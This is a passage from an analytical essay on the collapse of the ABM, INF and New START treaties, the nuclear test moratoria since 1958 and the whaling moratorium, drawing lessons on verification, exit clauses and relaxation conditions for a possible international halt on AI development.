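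The United States called the suspension legally invalid because New START had no provision for one. It stopped sharing its own data in March. Isachenkov (2023), in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, reported that a senior Russian diplomat said Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests. Moscow soon clarified that it would still announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. In June, Washington withheld further information in response. It also offered unconditional talks on a future arms control framework, according to Madhani (2023), in *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty*. Russia later refused to hold the talks while the United States supported Ukraine.

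Russia's suspension of New START left the limits in place but removed most of the means of checking them. Russia evidently valued the cap on American weapons more than the inspections. In a crisis, members of an AI halt might likewise expel inspectors while promising to stay within the halt's limits. The other members would then have to decide whether to treat this as a breach, so the agreement should probably specify in advance what happens when inspections stop.

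### Expiry without a successor

In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Trump told reporters that this sounded like a good idea, but no agreement followed. The treaty's terms allowed only one extension, which had already been used, so a second formal extension would have required an amendment and probably another Senate vote. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

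The two governments explain the outcome differently. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026), on the news site Antiwar.com, reports Russia's claim that the United States never answered Putin's offer. *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Russia's envoy in Geneva, who blamed an American wish to be free to use its spare nuclear capacity. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"; 2026), from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that the United States wanted a better agreement that included China.

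The United States and Russia may have agreed informally to do nothing drastic for six months after New START expired while they talked. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded two days after the expiry, mentioned a report of such a handshake deal. US officials denied any informal agreement to keep observing the limits. Even if the deal existed, its six months ended in August, and in late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that talks should already have begun.

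The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but gave no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They announced no negotiations on arms limits. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration would not force anyone to comply. Trump also said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, which is much less than an agreement on what those guardrails should be.

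Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes a small change in China's position: Xi's statement for the summit left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. This may not mean much, because Trump said the same morning that when China was asked to stop its build-up, it had asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons, which he said would be hard for him. A week before the summit, the Russian-led military alliance CSTO had expressed regret that nobody had taken up Russia's proposal to preserve the New START limits, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

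### Has either side exceeded the old limits?

By late September 2026, according to DeCamp, there was no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers since the treaty expired. He gives no source, and the lack of any sign is weak evidence about warheads, because satellite images can be used to count silos, submarines and bombers but can't show how many warheads a missile carries.

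The last data that both sides exchanged, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed Russian warheads, one below the limit, and 1,420 American ones. In a report to Congress covering 2024, the State Department judged that Russia had probably stayed close to the limit and might have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. It could not be more precise without inspections.

Launchers are easier to track. To comply with New START, the US Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its fourteen Ohio-class submarines, leaving 280 of 336 usable. *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), an article by a US Navy officer, still lists twenty usable tubes per submarine in October 2026. In 2025, Congress set aside $62 million to reopen the closed tubes, but the money could not be spent before March 2026, just after the treaty ended.

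The US submarine fleet may carry fewer missiles in future even without a treaty. The Navy plans to replace the Ohio class with twelve submarines of sixteen missile tubes each, for a total of 192. Howard considers this too few to deter Russia and China at once. Shipbuilding schedules and budgets can keep an arsenal from growing for years after a legal limit ends, so the calm since February 2026 doesn't prove that the United States or Russia has chosen restraint.

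Warheads are different, because both countries have spare ones in storage and missiles with room for them. Either country could deploy more than 1,550 without building new missiles. Similarly, if an AI halt capped the size of training runs but left large data centres intact, developers could quickly exceed the cap once it lapsed, and outsiders might not see them do it.

### Notice, inspections and states outside the treaties

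The three treaties gave different amounts of warning, and by the end none of them had working on-site inspections.

| | ABM Treaty | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice required to leave | Six months | Six months | Three months |
| How it ended | US withdrawal, June 2002 | US withdrawal, August 2019 | Expiry, February 2026 |
| Last on-site inspections | None provided for | 2001 | March 2020 |
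| Outside states that mattered | North Korea, Iran, Iraq | China | China, and for Russia also Britain and France |
| First known step beyond the limits | Silo construction after two days | US missile test after sixteen days | None by late September 2026 |

Six months' notice of the ABM exit gave Russia enough time to respond, because a missile defence takes years to build and Russia already had the missiles to overwhelm a small one. The INF notice period gave little legal protection, since both sides suspended their obligations on the day it began, but the United States still waited until August to test. Both governments knew New START's final date five years in advance but did not use the time to negotiate a replacement.

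Lapsed inspections do not explain why all three treaties ended. The ABM Treaty never had inspections, and the United States made no complaint about Russian compliance when it left. The lapse probably did more harm to the INF Treaty, but that treaty's inspectors had visited declared sites connected with the missiles of the 1980s, so they might not have found the 9M729 even if their visits had continued. The breakdown in relations over Ukraine stopped both the New START inspections and the talks on a successor.

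States outside the treaties contributed to the end of all three. The ABM and INF treaties did not limit North Korea or China, so as those countries developed missiles, the treaties' restrictions put the United States at a greater disadvantage. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035, and argue that bilateral treaties are no longer adequate. China replies that equal limits would be unfair while its arsenal is still far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and that a lower limit for China would become unfair later.

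That argument has kept China out of talks since Trump's first term. Adding a third power to a treaty is difficult because the newcomer has a reason to wait until it has caught up. An AI halt between the United States and China would face the same problem if another country approached the frontier. It would be easier to agree on terms for newcomers at the start, before anyone knew which country they would apply to.

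The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty carried little political risk because missile defence had broad support in Congress by 1999. By contrast, many Democrats and European allies opposed leaving the INF Treaty, and most voters in the 2019 survey wanted to stay, but none of them had a vote on the decision. Russia's parliament offered no real check either. It passed the law suspending New START a day after Putin sent it the bill.

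### Did the exit clause end any of the treaties?

Neither party used New START's exit clause, though it had the shortest notice period of the three treaties. Russia could have withdrawn in 2023 but instead suspended its participation, which the treaty did not allow. The treaty ended when its fixed term ran out. Keeping its limits would have required a joint decision, and the two governments never reached one, even though Russia had offered to keep the limits and Trump had spoken well of the idea. An AI halt with a fixed term could lapse in the same way if the term ran out while the parties were in a dispute about something else.

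The INF Treaty would probably have ended even without an exit clause, because the United States could have terminated it for material breach, the reason it gave for suspending its obligations. The clause made leaving simpler because the United States did not have to prove the violation to anyone. Russia had allegedly obtained the banned missile while it was still a party to the treaty, so a stricter clause would have kept the United States bound by a limit that Russia was ignoring.

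The exit clause may have mattered most for the ABM Treaty, because the United States had no breach to point to. Without the clause, the Bush administration would have had to get Russia's consent, make a doubtful claim that circumstances had fundamentally changed, or break the treaty. Bush wanted a missile defence badly enough that he would probably have gone ahead anyway, but it might have taken longer and lost him more support at home and abroad, since he was willing to wait six months before starting on the silos.

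The exit clause did not create the wish to leave in any of the three cases. A longer notice period would have delayed two of the endings and had no effect on the third. A procedure for adjusting the limits might have helped more with the ABM Treaty, since the United States at first asked only for a limited defence. But the two sides could already amend that treaty by agreement, and Russia refused to do so because it expected a small defence to grow into a large one. Drafters of an AI halt could reduce a similar fear by allowing the cap to rise only in fixed steps, each requiring a new decision.

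## Nuclear testing moratoria since 1958

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, and their pause broke down in 1961. The same three powers stopped again between 1990 and 1992, France and China followed in 1996, and none of the five has openly tested since. No treaty banning all tests was in force during either pause, so comparing them helps show what else can make a ban last.

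### The pause of 1958 to 1961

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. President Dwight Eisenhower responded in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) by offering to suspend American tests for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. Under the treaty he hoped for, the suspension would be renewed one year at a time, provided that the inspection system worked and the two sides were making progress on larger arms control measures, so it would lapse if diplomacy stalled.

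Negotiations opened on 31 October, and the United States stopped testing that day with a test series unfinished. Britain also stopped. The Soviet Union had been testing intensively in the Arctic since late September, and it continued at another site for a few days after the talks began. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower declared on 7 November that the Soviet tests had released the United States from its offer, but that it would not resume testing for the time being. The Soviet tests had just ended. The pause lasted almost three years because Eisenhower tolerated this early violation. Under the trigger strategy of the standard game-theory model, he would have resumed testing and ended the pause in its first week.

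The negotiators could not agree about underground tests. In *Memorandum of Meeting*, the State Department's record of a December 1959 discussion, Secretary of State Christian Herter recalled that the Geneva scientists had judged their network's ability to detect underground explosions largely from a single test. Later American tests suggested that such explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought, and Soviet experts disputed the new data. An AI halt could start with similarly thin evidence about verification, since nobody has yet tried to verify a limit on training runs inside a rival's data centres.

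On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the American moratorium would expire two days later. He said the United States would then be free to test but would announce any resumption in advance, and that its laboratories would continue weapons research and small-scale experiments. The United States did not test for another twenty months, although it had promised only to give warning.

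Meanwhile, advocates of low-yield battlefield weapons pressed both Eisenhower and his successor, John F. Kennedy, to end the moratorium (Burr and Montford, 2003). France had never joined the moratorium, and by April 1961 it had exploded four bombs in Algeria, which allowed the Soviet Union to argue that a Western power was already testing.

### The Soviet resumption

The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961, Washington time, that it would resume testing. The White House (1961) condemned the decision the same day. The first Soviet test took place on 1 September. Kennedy ordered American tests on 5 September, in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961), and the first took place on 15 September. By then the United States had announced ten Soviet tests, three of them in the megaton range.

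The United States responded quickly, but its test on 15 September 1961 was a small one underground. It did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union did. By early November 1961, the Soviet Union had carried out more than fifty tests, including the largest explosion ever made, of about 50 megatons. According to the opening pages of the history by Ogle, who had worked on the American tests, the return to testing was technically agonizing and very costly. The delay came entirely from American unreadiness, since the Soviet Union had announced what it was doing and detection took no time.

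US intelligence agencies tried to explain the Soviet decision to resume testing within a week, in *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961). They thought that Soviet leaders had probably decided in late July, after workers had spent many months preparing the test sites in case. The military reasons for testing had grown during the pause. The most urgent was probably the need for missile defences, and the armed forces also wanted lighter weapons that used less nuclear material. The dispute over Berlin added a political motive, since tests would show strength after other military gestures had failed to win concessions.

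The same estimate suggested that the Soviet Union had waited for the United States to test first and take the blame. When that did not happen, Moscow went ahead, announcing its decision two days before a conference of neutral states in Belgrade that would probably have condemned any resumption. The estimate was an adversary's hurried guess, but the number of tests in the following weeks supports its claim of long preparation.

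The moratorium did not forbid preparing for tests. After three years of weapons research, the Soviet Union had a long list of designs to test, and it could work through them within weeks while the United States was still getting ready. Developers who had prepared during an AI halt could likewise start many forbidden training runs at once.

Kennedy postponed underground tests in January 1963 to help the treaty talks. He wrote in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) that he had no intention of "again accepting an indefinite moratorium" and that the United States would stay ready to test at any time.

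### The partial ban of 1963

Kennedy sought a ban on all tests, but the two sides could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. On 5 August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each country could check the others' compliance from a distance. Verifying a ban on underground tests would have required the disputed inspections, so those tests remained lawful as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border.

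The treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development. The three signatories moved their tests underground and continued them for almost thirty years. *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025), a paper from the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports arms control, counts 2,056 nuclear tests since 1945, 1,528 of them underground. France and China did not sign the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

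In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The cap still allowed most of the work their weapons designers wanted to do. A cap on AI training runs could have the same weakness if negotiators chose the limit mainly because every party would accept it.

### How the main nuclear powers stopped

Mikhail Gorbachev began a unilateral pause in nuclear testing in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. In October 1991, he announced a one-year moratorium after a protest movement in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out 468 of its 715 tests, pressed Moscow to close the test site there. Russia has continued the moratorium ever since. France announced a pause in April 1992.

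American campaigners used the Soviet announcement to press Congress for a matching halt. President George H. W. Bush opposed one, but Congress attached it to a large spending bill in the autumn of 1992, and he reluctantly signed the bill. He promised to get the halt repealed the next year, but lost the election to Bill Clinton. A joint American and British test that was nearly ready in Nevada when the law took effect never took place.

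The law stopped all American tests until July 1993. It then permitted at most fifteen more, for purposes such as checking safety features. From October 1996 it prohibited testing unless another country tested after that date. Clinton extended the moratorium and used none of the fifteen permitted tests.

The last provision was a relaxation condition, a stated event that would end the restriction. India met it by testing in May 1998. The American prohibition then lapsed under its own terms, but the United States did not test. The law helped start the pause, but something else has sustained it since then.

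| State | Tests | Last test |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | October 1990 |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 |
| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 |
| India | 3 | May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 |
| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 |

France broke its own moratorium. In June 1995 the new president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests in French Polynesia, partly to gather data for simulating explosions on computers. After the first test, New Zealand and Chile recalled their ambassadors, rioters set fire to the airport in Tahiti, and shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine. France stopped in January 1996 after six tests, closed its Pacific test sites and backed a complete ban. The protests may have led Chirac to cancel two tests, but they did not prevent the other six, and France got the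 data he wanted.

China never joined the pause of the early 1990s. It kept testing new warheads until July 1996, shortly before the test-ban treaty was ready, and then announced a moratorium. France and China both chose when to stop. Countries behind the frontier of AI could ask for a similar final round of development before a halt, and the leading countries would have to decide whether to accept that in exchange for their participation.

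India and Pakistan tested within weeks of each other in May 1998. (The table counts nearly simultaneous explosions as one test, so India's five devices that month appear as two.) The five main nuclear powers and the UN Security Council condemned both countries, and India and Pakistan each soon declared a moratorium. The United States imposed sanctions on them but had lifted most of these by the end of 2001. North Korea is the only country to have tested this century. The Security Council imposed increasingly heavy sanctions on it, but these did not stop the tests. No other state used North Korea's tests as a reason to resume its own.

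### Why the comprehensive treaty is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions. India blocked the text at the negotiating conference in Geneva, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which approved it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. By October 2026, 188 states had signed it, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball. Kommersant reported in September that a 179th country had ratified it.

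The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, because all 44 states that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors must ratify it first. Nine of these ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

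In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that the United States could maintain its weapons without tests, and the monitoring network was unfinished. The first Trump administration said in 2018 that it would not seek ratification. Russia revoked its own ratification in 2023, which Putin presented as matching the American position. Russia remains a signatory and has said that it will not be the first to test.

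Helfer's remedies for weak treaties include requiring every important state to ratify before a treaty takes effect. The CTBT's long list of required states has so far kept it from taking effect, because each of the 44 got a veto and several had reasons to use it. An AI halt with a similar rule would need a much shorter list, or a way for the states that had ratified to bring it into force among themselves.

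Signing still has some legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. In 2016 the five main nuclear powers agreed that a nuclear explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the test ban treaty. But a signatory can end this obligation by stating plainly that it will never ratify. The treaty's requirement of six months' notice before withdrawal would protect the other states only if the treaty were in force.

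### What the monitoring network detects

The CTBT's organization already operates more than 90% of a planned worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Its instruments record shock waves in the ground, sound waves in the sea and air, and traces of radioactive material. The network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which had a yield below one kiloton, although many of the stations did not exist yet.

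Very small explosions can escape detection. The table summarises a 2002 assessment by the US National Academy of Sciences, which the Arms Control Association's 2025 paper reproduces.

| Yield (TNT equivalent) | Chance of hiding the test | What an experienced nuclear power could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 tonnes | Likely to stay undetected | Weapon safety, and whether a very small, simple bomb works |
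| 0.1 to 10 tonnes | Likely to stay undetected | Whether a simple bomb of around 100 tonnes works |
| 10 tonnes to 1–2 kilotons | Possible in some circumstances | Whether small, compact weapons work, and part of the design of a hydrogen bomb's first stage |
| 1–2 to 20 kilotons | Unlikely | Full development of some first stages and of low-yield hydrogen bombs |
| Above 20 kilotons | None | Full development of new hydrogen bombs |

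A state can reliably hide only nuclear tests that are of little military use. In 2012 the Academy concluded that even experienced nuclear powers would probably need several explosions of more than a kiloton before deploying a really new type of strategic weapon, and that the monitoring network and national intelligence would probably detect them. The doubtful cases are tests of between about ten tonnes and one or two kilotons.

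This convenient match comes from the physics of nuclear weapons. An AI halt might not have one, because better algorithms would keep shrinking the training run needed for a dangerous model.

The CTBT would also let member states demand inspections of suspicious sites at short notice, but nobody has that right until the treaty enters into force.

### The dispute over resuming tests

In 2019, the United States said Russia was probably carrying out very small nuclear explosions in secret. Russia called this a provocation. The American general who made the accusation was asked whether Russia was actually doing so, and replied only that it had the capability. In May 2020, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Arms Control Association's 2025 paper, American officials discussed a quick test to pressure Russia and China in arms talks, but did not go ahead.

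On 30 October 2025, Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. He told reporters that testing was appropriate because others were doing it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). Three days later, his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would involve no nuclear explosions (Fortune, 2025). Officials have since said the order was needed for parity with Russia and China, but a Hoover Institution analysis found it still unclear what size of test they had in mind. The day after Trump's announcement, 174 countries voted for an annual UN resolution supporting the CTBT and the moratorium, and only the United States voted against it.

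In November 2025, Putin told his officials to draft proposals on possible first steps towards preparing for tests. His spokesman stressed that this was not an order to begin preparing. According to the Russian state outlet RT en Español in *Rusia ante preparativos de EE.UU. para ensayos nucleares* (2026), the foreign ministry's position in September 2026 was that Russia would keep its moratorium but respond if the United States or anyone else tested.

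In early 2026, the United States made the more specific accusation that China had secretly carried out a nuclear explosion in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site, and had muffled the shock waves by decoupling, which usually means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing (Singh 2026, *US says it conducted experiment*). Kimball described the seismic data from that day as inconclusive. The network's records alone might not distinguish a small nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake.

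*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that at the end of August the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any new test could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race. A month later, the US nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). The Trump administration was also pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Such visits could become part of the dialogue on nuclear risks that the three presidents promised in Shenzhen in November.

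In October 2026, a year after Trump's order, Kimball said that no state was openly violating the ban. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because even if Trump had meant a full nuclear explosion, it could hardly have happened before spring 2027. The Arms Control Association estimated that the United States would need at least 18 months for even a simple underground demonstration, and 36 months or more for a large test that produced useful data. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* puts the time needed to conduct a test at 24 to 36 months.

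Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a nuclear explosion, which the CTBT bans but does not define. The United States, Britain and France interpret the treaty as banning any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Kimball says Russia and China accept the same standard, but some American officials suspect they apply a looser one. The Arms Control Association recommends neutron detectors at the test sites, which could show whether an experiment had started a chain reaction.

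### Why the second pause has lasted

One explanation for the pause is that computer simulation has replaced tests. The United States checks its weapons with computer models, lasers and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction, and its laboratory directors regard explosions as unnecessary. Brandon Williams, whom Trump chose to run the NNSA, told Congress in 2025 that he would not advise testing. But simulation cannot explain why the pause began, since the American simulation programme was still unproven when the Senate voted in 1999. The explanation also fits India and Pakistan poorly, because they have far less test data for their models. If American laboratories reported that they could no longer vouch for an important warhead without exploding one, and the United States still did not test, that would show that simulation was not the main reason for its restraint.

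Another possibility is that the countries with the most testing experience hold back because they have little to gain from further tests and much to lose if others catch up. CISAC's *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing*, from a security research centre at Stanford University, notes that China has carried out less than a twentieth as many tests as the United States and could use new ones to develop lighter, more sophisticated warheads. Experts interviewed for Losey's *Experts* (2025) also expected an American resumption to help other countries close the gap. This explains American restraint well but does little to explain why China has held back. If technical gains were decisive, China or India should be the first major power to resume, most likely while developing a new warhead. Proof that China did carry out a secret test in 2020 would support this view.

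Good detection probably deters large secret tests, but it does not stop a government that is willing to test openly, as the Soviet Union was in 1961 and North Korea was from 2006. If states held back mainly because they feared discovery, they would be cheating at yields just below what the network can detect. Neutron detectors at Lop Nur and at the Russian and American sites could settle whether future experiments there involve such cheating. Years of results showing none would suggest that the states had reasons for restraint besides the fear of getting caught.

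The remaining explanation is stigma. The anger at France in 1995 and the condemnation of India and Pakistan show that testing does diplomatic damage, and North Korea, the only country to have tested this century, was already among the most isolated. But France, India and Pakistan all went ahead when they wanted tests badly enough, and their punishment did not last long. The Soviet Union expected criticism when it resumed testing in 1961, and only timed its announcement to limit the damage. An open test by a major power would provide the best evidence of how much stigma matters. Stigma would look strong if the other powers condemned the test and kept their moratoria even though their weapons designers wanted to test. If they Instead resumed testing within a few years, that would show their restraint had depended mostly on everyone else's.

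The long pause probably owes more to countries having little reason to test than to the other factors. In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union were still improving their weapons quickly, and three years without tests made their military planners more eager to resume testing. By the 1990s the leading powers had mature designs, and France and China stopped only when they had finished the tests they most needed. Detection and stigma then gave countries that could still learn from testing a reason not to test, which may be why China has not resumed openly.

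An AI halt in the near future would be much more like the pause of 1958. Developers still gain a great deal from each larger training run, and they would want to try new ideas more as research continued. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the simulations that nuclear laboratories use to maintain existing weapons, which satisfy the military without producing new types of bomb. If AI developers found a way to build more capable systems without large training runs, they might willingly observe a cap on those runs, but the cap would no longer protect anyone.

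## The whaling moratorium and Japan's exit

The nuclear powers have kept their second testing pause largely because they had little left to gain from tests. The moratorium on commercial whaling has lasted about ten years longer, even though several countries still wanted to hunt whales and scientists had worked out how to set cautious catch limits. The International Whaling Commission adopted it with a plan to review it within a few years, and has never lifted it.

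The International Whaling Commission (IWC), set up under a 1946 convention, imposed the ban. The convention's stated purpose is to conserve whale stocks so that the whaling industry can develop in an orderly way. Its binding rules, including catch limits, are in an attached document called the Schedule. Changing the Schedule takes three-quarters of the votes cast, whereas a non-binding resolution needs only a simple majority. A government that objects to a change within 90 days is not bound by it.

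### The decision of 1982

Whalers killed nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). In 1972 a UN conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. The United States supported the moratorium from then on, as the chairman of the House Subcommittee on Human Rights and International Organizations (1982) recalled at a hearing. The whaling commission, which had 14 members in 1972, rejected the moratorium and continued to regulate each whale stock separately.

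In July 1982, 37 members attended the commission's annual meeting, many of them with no whaling industry. They adopted a moratorium by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, according to the conservation group WWF (2007). Abstentions don't count, so the proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes cast and would have failed if two of its supporters had voted against it.

The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* sets out the new rule, paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule. The rule set commercial catch limits for all stocks at zero for the 1985/86 season on the open sea and the 1986 season near the coasts, "and thereafter". The members undertook to keep it under review, "based upon the best scientific advice", and by 1990 at the latest to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and consider changing the rule and setting other catch limits.

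This wording required the members to carry out an assessment and consider its results, but not to lift the ban. It set no population size or other condition for restarting whaling. The ten-year moratorium proposed in Stockholm would have expired automatically, but the zero limits under paragraph 10(e) stayed in place until three-quarters of the members voting agreed to change them.

The members also had different reasons for voting for the ban. The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* mentions both scientific uncertainty, which made it hard to agree on catch limits, and "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling". Some governments wanted a pause until the science improved, and others wanted whaling to end. A vague promise of a review let both groups vote for the same text. An AI halt could similarly attract both governments that want time for safety research and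 governments that never want anyone to build superintelligence. They could leave that disagreement unsettled until somebody proposed lifting the halt.

### The review and the catch-limit procedure

The International Whaling Commission reached its 1990 deadline without setting any new catch limits. Its *Circular Communication to Commissioners and Contracting Governments* (1990) lists the changes to the Schedule that members adopted that July. The first replaced the dates in the catch limit tables with those of the next season.

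By then, the commission's Scientific Committee had assessed only some of the stocks, including that of the Antarctic minke whale, a small species that whalers had started hunting heavily only in the 1970s. The committee estimated its population at about 760,000, although later surveys led to an estimate of about 515,000.

The scientists were also designing a new way to set catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure. The old method had depended on facts about whale biology that nobody knew well. The new one needs only survey counts and records of past catches. In simplified form, the yearly limit for a stock is

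3m(D − 0.54)P

where P is the present number of whales, D is that number as a share of the population before whaling began, and m measures how fast the stock can grow. If D is below 0.54, the limit is zero. Suppose a stock has 50,000 whales and m is 0.01. If the stock is at 80% of its original size, whalers may take 390 a year, and if it is at 60%, they may take 90.

Nobody knows the exact values of P, D and m, so the procedure calculates results for the whole range of values that fit the data and sets the limit somewhat below the middle of those results. It also reduces the limit when surveys become out of date. The scientists tested it in hundred-year computer simulations with deliberate errors in the counts and catch records.

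This is a well-designed relaxation condition. It allows a little whaling when there is good evidence that a stock has recovered, and less when the evidence is weak or old. The parties to an AI halt could use a similar rule to raise the cap on training runs, but they would first need a measure comparable to a count of whales, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure the safety of an AI system.

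In 1993 the commission declined to adopt the procedure, and Philip Hammond, the chairman of the Scientific Committee, resigned in protest. The commission accepted the procedure the following year. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) explained that members had adopted the moratorium because the old rules for managing stocks were deficient. On that account, the commission now had the replacement it had been waiting for. But as WWF points out, members accepted the procedure only by resolution and never wrote it into the Schedule. They also told the scientists not to calculate any quotas with it until there was a system to enforce them, according to a statement by Greenpeace, IFAW and WWF, which all oppose commercial whaling.

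### The failed inspection scheme

The members had good reason to want inspections. In 1993 the Russian scientist Aleksei Yablokov revealed that Soviet whalers had falsified their reports for decades. Historians have since estimated that the Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported. Even a good formula would have produced useless catch limits from false records.

The planned Revised Management Scheme would have put observers on whaling ships and checked whether whalers kept to their quotas. Negotiators argued about who would pay, how to trace whale meat on the market and whether the scheme should cover the whales' suffering. They also disagreed about paragraph 10(e). The whaling countries wanted the ban to end when the scheme began, but many other members insisted on deciding that separately. The whaling countries therefore risked accepting expensive inspections and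 then losing the vote to end the ban.

In 2004 the International Whaling Commission instructed a working group to complete the Revised Management Scheme (*Report of the Revised Management Scheme Working Group*, 2005). Delegates acknowledged an impasse in 2006, and the talks ended the next year.

It is hard to tell how many governments were negotiating in good faith. A member that opposed all whaling could support strict inspections in public and benefit when the talks failed, because failure left the ban in place. The parties to an AI halt could avoid some of this by agreeing at the start how they would supervise AI development after the halt. If they left that decision until later, anyone who wanted a permanent halt could prolong it by demanding better verification, and such demands would be hard to distinguish from genuine caution.

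### Norway's objection and American pressure on Japan

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union used their right to object to the moratorium, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Norway never did, so the ban doesn't bind it. Russia also kept the Soviet objection, although the Soviet fleet had stopped commercial whaling in 1987.

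The United States had laws that threatened the fishing income of countries that objected to the moratorium. If the government certified that a country was undermining the whaling commission, one law required it to cut that country's fishing quota in American waters by at least half, and another allowed it to ban imports of the country's fish. Japan's fish catch off Alaska was worth far more than its whale catch. In November 1984 Japan agreed to give up commercial whaling by 1988, and the United States agreed not to certify Japan. American conservation groups sued because they thought the law required an immediate penalty, but the Supreme Court upheld the agreement five to four in 1986.

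Japan then withdrew its objection in stages between May 1987 and April 1988. By 1988, however, American companies were taking over the fishing grounds off Alaska, and Japan had lost its quota there anyway. Japan could not get its exemption back, because the 90 days for objecting had ended in 1983. The threat had worked only while the United States still had something to withhold, and a threat to deny advanced chips to a country that broke an AI halt would have the same limitation.

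Facing possible American sanctions, Norway also stopped commercial whaling after 1987, though it continued a small research hunt. According to EBSCO's *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban*, it resumed commercial whaling in 1993 with a quota of 296 minke whales. The United States threatened sanctions again but never imposed them. In 2001 the International Whaling Commission passed a resolution urging Norway to reconsider, according to its *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001), but Norway was acting within the rules.

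### Research permits and the World Court

Japan used another exception, Article VIII of the convention, which lets each government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research and decide how many whales may be killed. The article also requires that the whales be processed as far as practicable, so the meat could lawfully be sold. Japan's fleet took its last commercial catch in the Antarctic in the 1986/87 season, then returned in 1987/88 with research permits and killed 273 minke whales. The Antarctic research catch reached 866 whales in 2005/06.

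Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010, and in March 2014 the court ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four. The judges accepted that the Antarctic programme involved some research, but found that its scientific aims did not justify the number of whales it was designed to kill. Japan had planned to take about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year, but in 2012/13 it took only 103 minkes and no fin whales or humpbacks. The programme continued despite the shortfall, which suggested that the planned numbers had little to do with science.

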